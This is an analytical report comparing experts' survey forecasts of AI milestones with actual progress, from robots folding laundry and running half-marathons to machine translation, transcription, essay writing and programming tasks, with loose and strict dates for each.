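A robot that knows the position and angle of a rigid object, such as a mug, knows where every part of it is. Cloth can take any number of shapes, and its folds usually hide much of it. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel has no fixed geometry to memorise and no single correct place to grasp it, and that a small slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall. Every movement also changes the cloth's shape, so the robot has to locate the edges and corners again.

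The penalties in *ALOE* show what goes wrong when a robot folds clothes. *ALOE* penalised the robot for closing its gripper on nothing, picking up several layers at once, shaking the garment repeatedly, starting to fold before the garment was flat, and flattening it again halfway through. The last two are errors about which step comes next. A robot that sees a half-folded shirt has to work out from its shape what it has already done.

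Robots can correct most of these errors, which makes published success rates hard to compare. *FoldNet++* reports that most of its robot's failures were temporary and that the robot could usually restore the garment if it had enough time. Dyna's robot sometimes needs five attempts to catch a corner of the fabric. A robot with unlimited attempts can therefore have a very high success rate and still be slow. The milestone requires both speed and quality, so results with a time limit are the most informative. *χ₀* (2026), for instance, gave its robot 180 seconds to flatten and fold a T-shirt, and also counted garments per hour and repeated attempts. That limit is generous compared with the pace of a shop employee.

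Robots also have trouble with unfamiliar clothes and surroundings, whereas a shop employee can fold a new season's stock on a different table without retraining. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* changed the arrangement of the objects between training and testing, but kept the same objects. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) trained robots on four printed shirts on a white gridded tablecloth, then changed how the scene looked. Some robots had trouble finding a usable edge, and some repeated a step they had already finished.

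A competition among independent teams suggests that companies' own figures may be flattering. The best of 62 entries in the online round of the LeHome Challenge 2026 folded garments successfully 79.6% of the time, according to *Learning to Fold*, the winning team's account. That isn't directly comparable with Dyna's 99% or XYZ's 96%, since the tasks, garments and resources differed, but companies usually choose the clothes and conditions for their own tests. XYZ also says it has yet to develop an objective measure of its folding quality.

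Rivière and Denain judge folding laundry and tidying to be the household tasks closest to real use, partly because Physical Intelligence's models have worked in homes and with objects that were not in their training data. They also point out that a home robot can be five times slower than a person and still be useful if it works while the owner is out. Because a company can sell a slow folding robot, it has less reason to match a shop employee's speed than to make the robot more reliable, which may help explain why the strict milestone remains open.

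In 2016, survey respondents expected laundry to be the third of 32 milestones that AI would reach. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents placed it 22nd among the same 32, after Python code, essays and translation. Language models could already do much of that written work by then, so respondents had seen much of the evidence when they corrected the order.

### What robots can do in factories and homes

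In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable general model for controlling robots. In a test with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, humanoid robots worked on production lines in Hungary and Germany. They moved metal brackets from bins into the right containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One model tracked the order of the work while another controlled the arms and hands (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026).

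The test took place on a working production line, which makes it better evidence than a typical laboratory demonstration. However, the company did not disclose how many trials there were, how long they lasted or whether the robots kept up with the line, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. A 96% success rate may also be too low for a factory. If it applies to each bracket, a robot would pack ten brackets without an error only about two times in three. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse robots that unload boxes at over 99%, but that job is much simpler.

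Performance also varies a lot between tasks that seem equally easy to a person. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from 0% for the previous model, and took a hanging cup down in 75%, up from 29%. It swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, up from 0%. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands, running the July 2026 version, succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of attempts at screwing one in. Unscrewing is easier because the bulb starts correctly aligned.

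Tests of robots in ordinary homes use modest tasks. In one task from *RoboColosseum* (2026), for example, a robot has two and a half minutes to pick up a T-shirt and a pair of trousers from a table and put them in a washing machine. The lid is already open and the drum is empty.

### LEGO and house wiring

No public result comes close to the LEGO milestone, which requires a robot to be able to build any set. A large set has thousands of pieces, some only a few millimetres across, and the robot would have to press each one on firmly without breaking what it had already built. It would also have to follow hundreds of drawings in order, though reading the drawings is probably now easier than handling the pieces.

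Robots can already do some LEGO disassembly, which is easier than assembly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that separates LEGO structures into bricks and sorts the bricks by colour. In 2025 the start-up Generalist AI showed robot arms copying small structures that a person had just built from a few large bricks. This is real assembly, but it falls far short of building a full set from instructions, so the milestone still has no date, even on a loose reading.

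Evidence from similar tasks supports that judgement. Rivière and Denain place IKEA furniture assembly at the earliest of their five stages of development. In the closest demonstration they found, a robot held wooden planks in position while a person put in all the screws. They rate inserting small objects, such as keys, precisely into place only one stage higher. The robots they reviewed were typically three to five times slower than people at this kind of insertion and had not shown that they could handle new objects.

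The 2023 survey added a harder physical task. A robot has to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", given only a one-sentence description and the same information a human would get. Respondents expected this to come after every other physical task on the list, and it was one of six tasks out of 39 that they expected to take more than ten years.

That caution looks reasonable so far. Installing wiring in a new house means drilling, threading cable through walls and working on ladders, and every house is different. Robots are still learning much simpler cable work. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability and human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery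 packs, but a factory can present every pack in the same position.

### Running

Beijing has held half-marathons for humanoid robots alongside human races. These are a good test of the running milestone, although they are about four times as long as the 5 km it requires.

At the first race, in April 2025, the respondents' forecast of 2028 still looked optimistic. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, while the fastest man in the race for humans took just over an hour. Only six of the 21 robots finished. Tiangong Ultra fell once, and its team changed its battery three times. It navigated by following a person who ran ahead with a signalling device. Operators with remote controls ran beside many of the other robots.

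A year later the winning time was less than a third as long. A robot that steered itself, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, won the April 2026 race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, against a human record of about 57 minutes. Another Honor robot finished about two minutes earlier but did not win, because it was remote-controlled and the rules penalised that.

Honor's winning robot averaged about 2 minutes and 23 seconds per kilometre, or just under 12 minutes for 5 km. The men's road record for 5 km was 12 minutes and 49 seconds. The robot kept up its pace for more than 21 km, so it could surely have won a 5 km race. The robots had their own lane and no elite runner raced against the winner directly, but the milestone is about speed on city streets. It doesn't require runners and robots to share a lane or rule out remote control. April 2026 is therefore both the loose and the strict date,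 about two years before the forecast.

The respondents thus predicted running and laundry in the wrong order if the conditions are applied strictly, even though both are physical tasks. One likely reason is that running is easier to practise in simulation. Developers can train thousands of simulated robots at once, vary the ground and the robot's weight, and transfer the result to a real machine. A running robot touches little except the ground, which keeps its shape, and it repeats nearly the same movement with each step. Powerful motors and good cooling also help. With cloth, a simulation has to predict how a soft object bends, slides and sticks to itself, and small errors soon make the simulated garment look different from the real one. Moravec's paradox, the claim that movement is hard for machines while logic is easy, is therefore too broad to explain the order of these milestones.

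### Truck driving, retail and surgery

The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do whole occupations better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecasts were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to reach this point in retail after 10 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it after 20. The two groups' forecasts for truck drivers were almost the same, at 10.2 and 10.6 years. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for all three occupations than those in 2016.

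Trucks are the furthest along. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. At the truck maker's request, it soon put an observer, who did not drive, back in the driver's seat. It has since added longer routes. Kodiak has supplied driverless trucks that carry sand on private roads in the Texas oil fields. These services show that the core ability exists, but motorways in dry weather and private roads are among the easiest places to drive a truck. Truck drivers also have to deal with crowded city streets, snow, awkward loading bays and breakdowns. A company would also have to show that its trucks were cheaper to run, including the cost of supervising them. The 2027 forecast could still be right, but only if driverless trucking expands rapidly.

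Progress in driving fits a wider pattern. Rivière and Denain found that robots that mainly move around, such as delivery robots, were already in commercial use, whereas most robots that handle objects were still in the laboratory. Folding laundry requires a robot to touch objects in exactly the right way, while a truck has to avoid contact.

Retail work combines both kinds of task with conversation. A language model can answer customers' questions and recommend products, but a salesperson in a clothing store also tidies shelves, fetches sizes and folds the clothes customers leave out. The respondents expected machines to fold laundry nine years before they could do the whole job, which makes sense because folding is part of it. Since folding has taken longer than expected, the forecast of 2031 for the whole job looks early for clothing stores, though not necessarily for shops where most of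 the work is talking.

Humans still perform most surgery, and the surgical robots in hospitals are largely instruments that a surgeon controls. But in 2025, researchers led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot that had learned from videos of operations clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders without human help, correcting its own mistakes. The organs came from dead pigs, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or breathing, and it was slower than a surgeon. The respondents' forecast of 2053 leaves plenty of time for the remaining steps.

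## Translation, speech, essays and factual answers

The 2016 respondents expected robots to fold laundry before AI managed any of the survey's ten language tasks. Robots still haven't matched a shop employee at folding, but AI systems had performed some version of all ten language tasks by early 2024. The table gives the dates as of December 2026.

| Milestone | Median after 2016 | Loose date | Strict date |
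|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions, better than an expert | 7.2 years (2023) | December 2021 | Not yet reached |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 7.8 years (2024) | September 2022 | November 2024 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 8 years (2024) | March 2018 | November 2025 |
| Telephone banking | 8.2 years (2024) | February 2024 | Not yet reached |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 9 years (2025) | May 2022 | Not yet reached |
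| High-grade school history essay | 9.6 years (2026) | November 2022 | March 2023 |
| Open-ended factual questions, better than an expert | 9.8 years (2026) | December 2021 | Not yet reached |
| Questions without definite answers | 10 years (2026) | December 2021 | November 2022 |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 10 years (2026) | September 2022 | Not yet reached |
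| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual text | 16.6 years (2033) | February 2024 | Not yet reached |

Six of the ten milestones have no strict date. For most of these, nobody seems to have run the test that the wording calls for, so the missing dates are little evidence of what current systems could do.

### Translation

The survey set a fairly low standard for translation, since the system only has to match someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. The task is still hard because the system has to do this for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

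A Microsoft team showed the core ability in March 2018. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that the team's system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, and significantly better than crowdsourced non-professionals. The comparison with non-professionals matters more here because the milestone compares AI with amateurs.

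Other researchers soon disputed the claim of parity with professional translators, partly over what "parity" means. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) sets out two definitions. Under one, a bilingual judge considers the human and machine translations equally good. Under the other, their scores show no statistically significant difference, which can happen despite a real gap if the sample is small or noisy. The researchers also found that some of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. When they kept only sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine's.

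Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, found that raters preferred human translations more strongly when they compared whole documents than when they compared single sentences. Someone reading one sentence can't tell that the system translated a name differently elsewhere, or that "she" refers to the wrong person. March 2018 is therefore a loose date for human parity, and it is based on one pair of languages, one direction and one type of text.

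For the strict date, the best evidence comes from the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where annotators score machine translations alongside a human one. In the contests that used a detailed error count, the human translation came first in five of six language pairs across 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024 (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026, *REBEAL*). But the human translations varied widely in quality. In the one earlier pair where the human translation didn't come first, Chinese to English in 2023, it came 12th out of 16 and had errors in 87% of its segments.

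The 2025 contest covered all three languages named in the survey. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports scores out of 100 for texts including news, social media posts, speech and fiction. Wherever they had enough material to choose from, the organisers picked difficult passages.

| From English into | Professional human | Best system | GPT-4.1 |
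|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 80.8 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 84.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 77.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 68.0 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, did best overall and matched or beat the human translation in 10 of 16 language pairs. It did much worse in Egyptian Arabic, scoring 60.6, and systems there tended to write formal standard Arabic instead of the dialect. GPT-4.1, OpenAI's general model, was close to professional level in all three of the survey's languages, scoring within four points of the professionals in each. Systems still lagged in smaller languages such as Icelandic, but the milestone covers only popular ones.

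The scores deserve some caution because a single annotator judged the Czech translations, and the 39 who judged the Chinese ones agreed only weakly with each other. The contest also tested translation out of English far more than into it.

None of these contests includes an untrained bilingual, but two studies come close. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) compared GPT-4 with junior, medium and senior translators. A junior might be a graduate student in languages with a year or two of experience, which is above the survey's standard. The researchers had to forbid machine translation because translators now rely on it heavily. GPT-4 made about as many errors as the juniors and more than the others. In a set of tricky English-to-Russian passages that Kocmi and colleagues describe, the best systems of 2025 still made the kinds of mistakes that beginners make in translation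 courses, which puts them roughly at the beginner's level that the milestone requires.

Models do much worse on *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,456 examples that current models get wrong, each with rules that a correct translation must follow. One English sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100 metres world record, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. On the part of the collection used for scoring, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42% of examples, while the human translations passed about 99%.

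Most bilingual people would translate the nurses correctly without any training, so the benchmark exposes a real weakness in the models. But it doesn't measure how good they are on most texts. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it, and the person who wrote each human translation also wrote the rules. Other annotators who scored a sample gave the humans 81 and Gemini 77 before seeing the rules, and 91 and 68 after seeing them.

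On a strict reading, the milestone was met in November 2025, when the results of the WMT contest came out. That is more than a year after the median forecast, although the 2024 results suggest that AI had the ability at about the forecast time.

### Transcription and reading aloud

The transcription milestone requires a system to transcribe speech in a variety of accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person can. These conditions made sense in 2016 because the Chinese company Baidu had shown in late 2015 that its Deep Speech 2 system could beat people at transcribing clear recordings of read text but made almost twice as many errors as people on speech recorded in noisy places.

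The loose date is September 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including a range of accents, bad microphones and background noise. On a small set of recordings, it made only slightly more errors than professional transcribers. Alexander and Levermore counted the milestone as met by early 2023.

A direct comparison in noise came later, in November 2024, when Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff published a test of Whisper's large version against British listeners. The speech was mixed with steady noise or the sounds of a pub, and some of the speakers wore face masks. Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about level. The strict date is based on this test, but that date is slightly generous because the test varied the noise and not the accents.

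The milestone for reading aloud is harder to date because it requires fooling an expert. By the end of 2017, listeners rated Google's Tacotron 2 nearly as natural as recordings of a professional, but they still preferred the recordings when they heard both. In May 2022, Microsoft's NaturalSpeech became the first system for which listeners showed no statistically significant preference for the human recordings. That test used single sentences, and the human reader was a volunteer who records audiobooks. A voice actor reading a long passage has to pace a story and give characters different voices, and an expert would listen for both. There seems to be no public test of this kind, so the date remains open under a strict reading of the milestone.

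### Factual questions and telephone banking

Three milestones involve answering questions. The first covers facts that are easy to find online, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. The second covers open-ended questions, such as why the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave. In both cases the system has to find its answer on the internet and do better than an expert who also has internet access. The third covers questions with no definite answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor, and the system only has to give good answers.

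According to Alexander, the judges credited ChatGPT with five milestones when OpenAI released it in November 2022, including all three question tasks. Respondents to the 2022 survey had just predicted that the question tasks would take four to ten years. But ChatGPT could not search the internet at the time, and two of the three tasks require that.

An earlier OpenAI system, WebGPT, did search the web in December 2021. To answer questions from a Reddit forum, it entered search terms, opened pages, collected quotations and then wrote a short answer with references. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those that people had written using the same browser. These people were contractors, not experts on each topic, so the result gives only a loose date for the question tasks.

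The condition "better than an expert" is awkward for simple facts because an expert with a search engine gets nearly all easy questions right, which leaves a machine little room to do better. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose partly because its models got them wrong, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly from memory in 2024. A version with web search answered 90% correctly in 2025. A person who answered a sample of the questions agreed with the official answers about 94% of the time. Newer models may well be ahead of people, but dating the milestone strictly would require a comparison with experts, and none seems to exist.

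Telephone banking, the most practical of the ten tasks, requires a system to handle customers' requests, including unusual ones, as well as human operators do, without annoying customers more. The closest early success was in text chat. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, said its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, with satisfaction scores equal to those of human agents. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said the company would recruit people again because its focus on cost had lowered quality.

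AI's record is weaker on the telephone. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It reversed the decision a month later, when the staff union pointed out that calls were increasing. These were business decisions, not tests, and AI models have improved a good deal since. But no bank appears to have published evidence that callers are as happy with a machine as with a person.

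### The history essay and its graders

The essay milestone requires AI to write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI had not reached it, but Alexander dated it to 2023 and called the 2016 forecast exactly right.

Most of the evidence available to Levermore was of passing grades. In Harker Aquila's *How Smart is ChatGPT?* (2023), an article from an American school newspaper, a history teacher graded ChatGPT's answer to a question from a past Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which high-school students take for university credit. He passed it and found much of the content correct, but thought the order of the points was odd. The answer called the signing of a treaty a change in relations, when the treaty only marked one. A British history teacher gave 5 out of 9 to a ChatGPT essay on the survey's example,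 the whaling industry and the industrial revolution. She praised its grammar and structure, but wanted deeper analysis and more historical detail.

Other essays got better marks. A philosophy professor in Michigan read what he called the best paper in his class, then learned that the student had used ChatGPT. But outsiders couldn't tell how much the student had edited, and it was a university paper about religion. Individual marks also depend heavily on the teacher, the prompt and the number of attempts.

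Stronger evidence came two weeks after Levermore published his verdict. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it had scored 5, the top mark, on the AP US history exam, which combines essays with multiple-choice questions. People experienced in grading such essays marked the written part. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had scored 4. In a German study later that year, about a hundred teachers rated argumentative essays on 90 topics and gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks than those by students. The students had posted theirs on an online forum, so they may not have been the best writers in their schools.

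Levermore and Alexander can therefore both be right, because Levermore was asking about February and Alexander about the whole year. Levermore later said that GPT-4 probably met the condition. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, so by the survey's test the essay was feasible before either of them graded it.

The condition about plagiarism detectors is more ambiguous. In 2016 schools used software that compared an essay with many existing texts and highlighted matching passages. A language model that writes new sentences will usually pass such a check. After ChatGPT appeared, companies began to sell detectors that instead estimate whether a machine wrote the text. If the milestone includes these, the essay has to be good and also read as if a person wrote it.

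The older meaning is better because the respondents could hardly have been thinking of tools that did not exist yet. Even the history teacher in Harker Aquila who objected to students using ChatGPT conceded that it might not technically count as plagiarism. The newer detectors would also be an unreliable test. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught only 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and withdrew it within six months. With the older meaning, the strict date is March 2023.

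The dispute matters for judging the dates but hardly affects the order, because the essay task's loose and strict dates are only four months apart and no other language task on the list has a date between them.

### How one model learned several tasks

Forecasting these tasks separately made sense in 2016 because researchers built a separate system for each. Translation systems learned from sentences paired with their translations, and transcription systems learned from recordings paired with transcripts. A better translation system did little to help researchers build systems that could answer questions or write essays.

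A language model learns from ordinary text by predicting what comes next. It splits the text into words or pieces of words and gives each possible next piece a probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

At each step the model gets a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if it gave the right word a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, billions of them in a large model, to make the average penalty smaller.

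Text on the web contains examples of most of the written tasks in the survey, so making one penalty smaller improves the model at all of them, and nobody has to tell it which task it is learning. If a page includes the words "the French for cheese is", a model that knows the word "fromage" gets a smaller penalty than one that doesn't. When a page prints a paragraph in English and then in German, the best way to predict the German is to translate the English. The penalty is also smaller on a forum thread if the model can predict a sensible answer to a question, and on student essays if it can predict how an argument continues.

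In February 2019 OpenAI found an early, weak form of this ability in GPT-2. The model would summarise an article if someone added "TL;DR" at the end, since people on the web write that before a summary. It could also translate a little after seeing a few example pairs, though much worse than specialised systems. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger and could attempt many kinds of tasks from a few examples in the prompt.

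GPT-3 still tended to continue a text when the user wanted an answer. Given a question, it might list more questions, as many web pages do. OpenAI fixed much of this with a second stage of training. People wrote example answers to a range of requests and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI then trained the model to produce the kind of answer they preferred. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same process. Most of its knowledge was already in the underlying model, and the second stage made that knowledge available on request for many tasks at the same time. The same models also wrote code.

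Speech systems developed similarly. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time and predicts the transcript piece by piece, much as a language model would. A marker at the start of its output determines whether it transcribes the words in the original language or translates them into English, so one model does two tasks that the survey listed separately. Some newer systems for reading text aloud represent speech as a sequence of codes and predict those codes.

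General models have since overtaken many specialised ones. Kocmi and colleagues report that most teams in the 2025 WMT contest built their entries on language models. Zouhar and colleagues found that Google Translate passed about 2% of a set of difficult examples and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42%, although contributors could see both systems' mistakes when choosing the examples.

On the same benchmark, general language models passed 7% of the examples on average, 13% when they first wrote their own rules, and 90% when they were given the rules for each example before translating. Some of the jump to 90% is trivial, because a rule may give away the right word. But it also suggests that the models often have the knowledge they need and don't detect that a sentence contains a trap.

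### Languages with little data

Text prediction works best with enormous amounts of text. Two of the survey's milestones rule out most of that text, much as the Go milestone limits the number of practice games.

The harder of the two milestones requires a system to translate a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of experts would, using a single document that exists in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone. The closest experiments use Kalamang, a language of West Papua that has fewer than 200 speakers and barely appears on the web. Researchers give a model a grammar book of several hundred pages, a word list and some translated sentences, and ask it to translate new ones. In February 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read all of this material at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same sources.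 It was clearly worse than that person at translating Kalamang into English, the direction the milestone requires.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) separated the book's example sentences from the rest of its text, including the explanations of grammar, and found that almost all of the benefit came from the examples. One of them is "bal se sorat koraru", which means "The dog has bitten the fish". The book also breaks such sentences down word by word, here into "dog", a marker for something that has already happened, "fish" with an ending that marks the object, and "bite".

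Breakdowns like this may help with translation where explanations don't. To improve translation in both rare and common languages, *GrammaMT* (2024) adds them to the prompt next to the translated examples, or has the model write its own breakdown before translating.

These findings are fairly encouraging for the milestone, because a Rosetta Stone provides parallel text but no grammar lessons. But the Kalamang materials include a dictionary and a linguist's analysis, and success was judged against one person who had studied them rather than a team of experts, so February 2024 is only a loose date for the milestone.

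The other milestone is to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from films with subtitles. The wording leaves it unclear which language is spoken in the films. If they are in another language and have subtitles in the new one, the system gets no examples of the speech it has to translate. If both the speech and the subtitles are in the new language, it gets no translations. In either case, it would have to infer what is missing from what it knows of other languages.

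September 2022 is a loose date for the speech translation milestone, because OpenAI released Whisper that month. Whisper learned to translate speech from web audio with matching text, which is close to learning from subtitles, but OpenAI did not restrict what the model could learn about any one language. A lab that wants a good speech translator will use every kind of data it can find, so nobody has much reason to run the test the survey describes.

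### The order within the group

By the loose dates, translation came more than four years before the essay, as experts predicted, but by the strict dates the essay came first by more than two and a half years. One set of good marks is enough for the essay, whereas translation needs results for many languages and types of text, and smaller or harder languages took longer.

The respondents predicted only one part of the order well. They put translating a newly discovered language last by a wide margin, and by loose date it did come last, tied with telephone banking. The other nine tasks form 36 pairs, of which 31 have a clear order in both the forecasts and the loose dates. The respondents got 15 of those 31 wrong, about as many as they would have by guessing.

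The predicted order matches the strict dates even less well. Four of the tasks have a strict date, and the respondents expected transcription first, then translation, the essay, and questions without definite answers. The actual order was questions, essay, transcription, translation, so the respondents misordered five of the six pairs.

This is weaker evidence against the respondents than it sounds, because most gaps between the medians Grace and colleagues report for these nine tasks are within the likely sampling error. The order also changes in the fixed-probabilities answers Levermore lists, where transcription drops from second place into a five-way tie at ten years, and translation and the essay tie at seven. The forecasts barely distinguish between these tasks, and once one kind of model could do most of them, the order in which AI achieved them depended on details such as which product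 a lab released first.

The larger mistake in the group was predicting telephone banking too early. The fixed-probabilities answers put it second, at six years, and even the combined median puts it ahead of the essay. It probably sounded easy because the conversations are short and the questions repeat. A language model can learn from text what bank employees say. But to replace a lost card, it also has to confirm who is calling, use the bank's own systems and avoid costly errors, and the bank has to trust it to do this without a person checking.

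## Computer programming and machine learning research

The language models that learned to translate and write essays also learned to program, because the public web contains a large amount of code. The 2016 respondents expected AI to fold laundry before it could write simple Python programs, but a language model could write such programs by early 2022.

The 2016 survey had two milestones about algorithms, and the 2023 survey added five larger tasks in software and machine learning research. The table gives the dates as of December 2026.

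| Milestone | Median forecast | Place among 39 tasks in 2023 | Loose date | Strict date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 6.2 years after 2016 (2022) | 23rd | July 2020 | Not yet reached |
| Write readable Python for algorithms such as quicksort | 8.2 years after 2016 (2024) | 1st | July 2021 | February 2022 |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 (2023 survey) | 14th | September 2024 | Not yet reached |
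| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 (2023 survey) | 18th | November 2024 | March 2026 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | By 2033 (2023 survey) | 33rd | November 2024 | August 2025 |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | After 2033 (2023 survey) | 35th | December 2025 | Not yet reached |
| Write a publishable machine learning paper | After 2033 (2023 survey) | 37th | March 2025 | Not yet reached |

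### Sorting a list and writing a program that sorts

Quicksort is a standard way to put a list in order. The program picks one number, moves smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, and then does the same to each side. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, it might pick 5, which leaves 2 and 1 on the left and 8 on the right, so only the left side still needs sorting.

For the Python milestone, a system gets a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort sorting lists, and has to write concise, efficient, readable code. The other milestone only requires a neural network to sort lists, and the network doesn't have to show its method. But the lists must be much longer than any it trained on, and nobody may give it the form of the solution.

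That second milestone came from research already under way when the respondents answered. Researchers trained a separate network for each algorithm, then tested whether it had learned a general procedure or a method that worked only on short inputs. Grace and colleagues told respondents that a design called the Neural GPU could already add numbers far longer than those in its training. Another, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, could sort longer lists, but only after training on records of every step a sorting program takes, which reveal most of the solution.

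In 2017 Jonathon Cai, Richard Shin and Dawn Song taught such networks to call themselves on smaller and smaller pieces of a problem, so that a long list never produced an unfamiliar situation. In July 2020 a DeepMind team described networks that sorted lists of any length and, after further training by trial and error, did so more efficiently than the algorithm they had first imitated. The loose date is based on that result, which doesn't meet the strict condition because the networks began by copying a known method.

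A current language model can write a sorting program, run it and sort a million numbers, but its training data included thousands of sorting programs, which show the form of the solution. Few labs have reason to train a network to sort without that help, because every programming language comes with a sorting function. The milestone therefore remains unmet on a strict reading, mainly because researchers found an easier way to get the same result.

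The 2016 respondents expected list sorting two years before Python code, a gap within the likely sampling error. Grace and colleagues found that by 2023 respondents expected Python code before any of the other 38 tasks and list sorting 23rd, just before laundry.

### How predicting code replaced searching for it

Systems that wrote readable code in 2016 mostly worked by search. DeepCoder, which researchers from Microsoft and the University of Cambridge described that November, wrote programs of up to five lines in a small language with 34 functions. Five lines allow 34⁵, or about 45 million, sequences of functions, not counting the choice of inputs for each function. A neural network predicted which functions were likely from example inputs and outputs, and the search tried those first. But a 20-line program allows about 4 × 10³⁰ sequences, too many for good predictions about single functions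 to make the search practical.

A language model trained on public code avoids most of the search because it predicts each piece of the program from everything before it. Suppose a quicksort function is 60 pieces of text long and only one version is acceptable. If the model picks the right piece 95% of the time, then 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, of its attempts will be correct. At 99% per piece, the figure is 55%. Even the weaker model is useful if a computer can test its programs, because the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is

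1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A program can be written in many acceptable ways, which makes programming easier than it would be if only one exact version were correct. Code is also easier to check than essays, since a computer can test millions of programs without a human grader. Labs later used such tests to train models by trial and error.

In July 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public repositories. The company tested it on 164 new problems, each with a short description and often a few examples. The original GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex solved 29% on the first attempt, and for 70% of the problems at least one of 100 attempts was correct. OpenAI thought that a strong student who had finished an introductory programming course would do better, so July 2021 is only an approximate date for this milestone.

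In February 2022, James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues published stronger evidence from a test of Codex on real exams from an introductory university programming course. Codex would have ranked 17th in a class of 71. Such courses teach simple algorithms, so the strict date for this milestone is February 2022, about two and a half years before the median forecast.

The date of the Python milestone depends on whether "given only" a definition and some examples describes just the instructions for the task or also the system's training. The phrase more naturally describes the instructions. The survey's Atari milestones explicitly forbid game-specific knowledge, and the Python milestone has no comparable rule. If the phrase also covers training, no model trained on public code can qualify, because quicksort appears in that code many times.

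### Websites, fine-tuning and security flaws

At the time of the 2023 survey, models could write short programs but usually needed a person to run them, report the errors and ask for the next part. The survey's new tasks required whole projects "without more input from humans". Respondents expected AI to build a payment website first, then fine-tune a language model, patch a security flaw, replicate a paper and finally write one. They ranked patching the security flaw three places after winning the Putnam mathematics competition, and also after folding laundry and assembling any LEGO set.

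The main advance since then has been the coding agent, a language model that writes a command, receives the result of running it, and uses that result to write the next command. An agent can therefore find its own mistakes, whereas Codex had to get a program right without running it.

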